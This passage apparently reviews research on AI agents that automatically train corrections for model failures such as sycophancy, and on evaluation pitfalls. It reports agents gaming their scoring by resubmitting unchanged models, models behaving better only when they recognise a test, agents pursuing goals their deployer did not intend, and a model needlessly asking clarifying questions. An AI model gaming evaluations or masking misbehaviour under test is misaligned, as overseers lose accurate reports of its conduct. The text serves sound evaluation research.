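The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, which favours methods that help on every benchmark. A method that closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0 of the gap on three benchmarks scores zero, although its ordinary average is 0.53. The score rose over time for all ten failures, but much of the gap often remained. In two tests on sycophancy, for instance, the complete system closed 23 and 29 per cent of it.

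Chen and colleagues checked for side effects by testing general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following. They rejected a method if the trained model's 95 per cent interval on any of these tests was entirely below the original model's interval. This rule catches large losses but can miss moderate ones. With 400 questions and scores near 50 per cent, each interval would extend about 5 points either way, so the rule could miss a loss of almost 10 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the methods may also harm untested abilities.

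#### What the agents never saw

The agents knew which benchmarks would score them but did not see the test questions. Chen and colleagues also kept one further benchmark per failure completely hidden from the agents, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on it for all ten failures. The team then used this hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods and tested the winners in two more ways. First, they used Petri, a tool in which a language model tries to provoke misbehaviour over several turns, and the trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison. Second, they applied the same training method to models up to 4.7 times as large, and the gains on the hidden benchmark also held up.

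This is good evidence that the corrections carry over to new tests of the same failure. The improvement did not generalise when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, so the variety of training targets seems to matter. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks.

They also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the early version's score in the Petri audit reached 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score, so the 65 per cent is not a result on a held-out test.

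#### The comparison with 28 researchers

The paper also compares the agents' methods with 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for at least a year. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the best agent method outperformed them on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to outperform the best human idea.

The comparison isn't direct, as Chen and colleagues say. Each person had up to eight hours to write down an idea but could not see its results and improve it, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high. Several human ideas also failed the test for side effects and counted as zero. Only four of the seven failures had a human idea that passed this test and scored above zero.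 Chen and colleagues read the comparison as evidence that agents can try far more methods than people can.

Some agents tried to exploit the same randomness. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a better score by chance.

### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

A model may behave better in a test because it recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If training makes the model better at recognising tests, its measured misbehaviour can fall even though it behaves no better in real use. For example, if a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of runs when it recognises a test and in 12 per cent when it does not, recognising more tests will lower its measured rate of misbehaviour even if neither of those percentages changes.

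| | Runs in which it recognises the test | Measured misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 12 = 10% |
| After training | 80% | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4% |

The measured rate falls by more than half, but users would still see 12 per cent.

Comparing only the runs in which the model doesn't mention a test may not solve this. The model may recognise a test without saying so, and training may change how often it says so. The scenarios that look most artificial may also be the ones in which misbehaviour is least tempting.

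In a better experiment, the evaluator writes two versions of each scenario, one that is obviously a test and one that closely resembles real use, and runs the model on both before and after training. In the invented example, if training had only made the model better at recognising tests, the rate in the realistic version would stay at 12 per cent. A fall to 3 per cent would mean that the behaviour itself had improved. This works only if the trained model still mistakes the realistic version for real use, so the evaluator also has to measure how often the model recognises it as a test before and after training.

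In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that increased evaluation awareness. This precaution is sensible, but its value depends on how well they could measure awareness, and it doesn't show how the model would behave without the awareness it already had. More generally, training against a detector can teach a model to pass the detector without fixing the underlying problem.

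### One prompt is not enough

A correction's effect can also depend on the system prompt used to test it. *AgentMisalignment*, a benchmark of nine evaluations, measures how often agents pursue goals their deployer didn't intend when nobody is attacking them. It reports that giving the agents different personalities exposed widespread vulnerabilities. A drop in misalignment under one prompt is therefore evidence that the correction works with that prompt, but the next developer will probably use a different one. Evaluators should compare the corrected and uncorrected agents under several personalities and report the worst result as well as the average.

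Training can create this dependence. In inoculation prompting, developers train a model on bad examples under an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", so that it treats the bad behaviour as specific to that instruction. According to Tagade and colleagues, the model can then also be misaligned under other system prompts with a similar meaning. A test that uses only the model's default prompt may miss this misalignment.

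### Using interventions to steer an agent

Zavattari and colleagues treated each intervention as a sign of where inside the model a mistake arises. A program that knew the right answer decided when to intervene, although the paper's title suggests that users did. An independent person who checked 60 episodes agreed closely with the program (kappa 0.90).

Their agent sees three items and a short request, such as "Ship the Sam draft now", and must either act or ask one question. They studied the mistake of asking which draft the user means when only one fits. They trained two probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity. One predicts whether the model is about to ask a question, and the other predicts whether the request is ambiguous. If the probes predict that the request is clear but the model will ask anyway, the system shifts the internal activity towards acting.

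They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B in three repetitions with 200 new episodes each. Failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. Telling the model in its system prompt not to ask unnecessary questions made matters worse in all three repetitions. The steering had a small drawback, because the agent acted without asking on slightly more of the roughly 100 ambiguous requests (11, 8 and 9 times, compared with 8, 6 and 5). The new episodes were very similar to the old ones, so this shows only that the correction carries over to new tasks of the same kind.

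The researchers then tried to make the correction permanent by fine-tuning the models on the program's corrections. On gemma-2-2b, training only the layers that seemed to control the decision taught the model never to ask. It acted on all 100 clear requests and all 100 ambiguous ones, so it would have scored perfectly on a test with only clear requests. Training all the layers worked well on that model. On Qwen2.5-3B, however, training only the selected layers met every criterion set in advance, while training all of them made the model stop asking 11 to 14 of about 100 legitimate questions. Zavattari and colleagues wrote down two rules for predicting which method would suit a new model, and both failed. For now, a developer has to try the correction on each model and test it on both requests where the model should ask and requests where it shouldn't.
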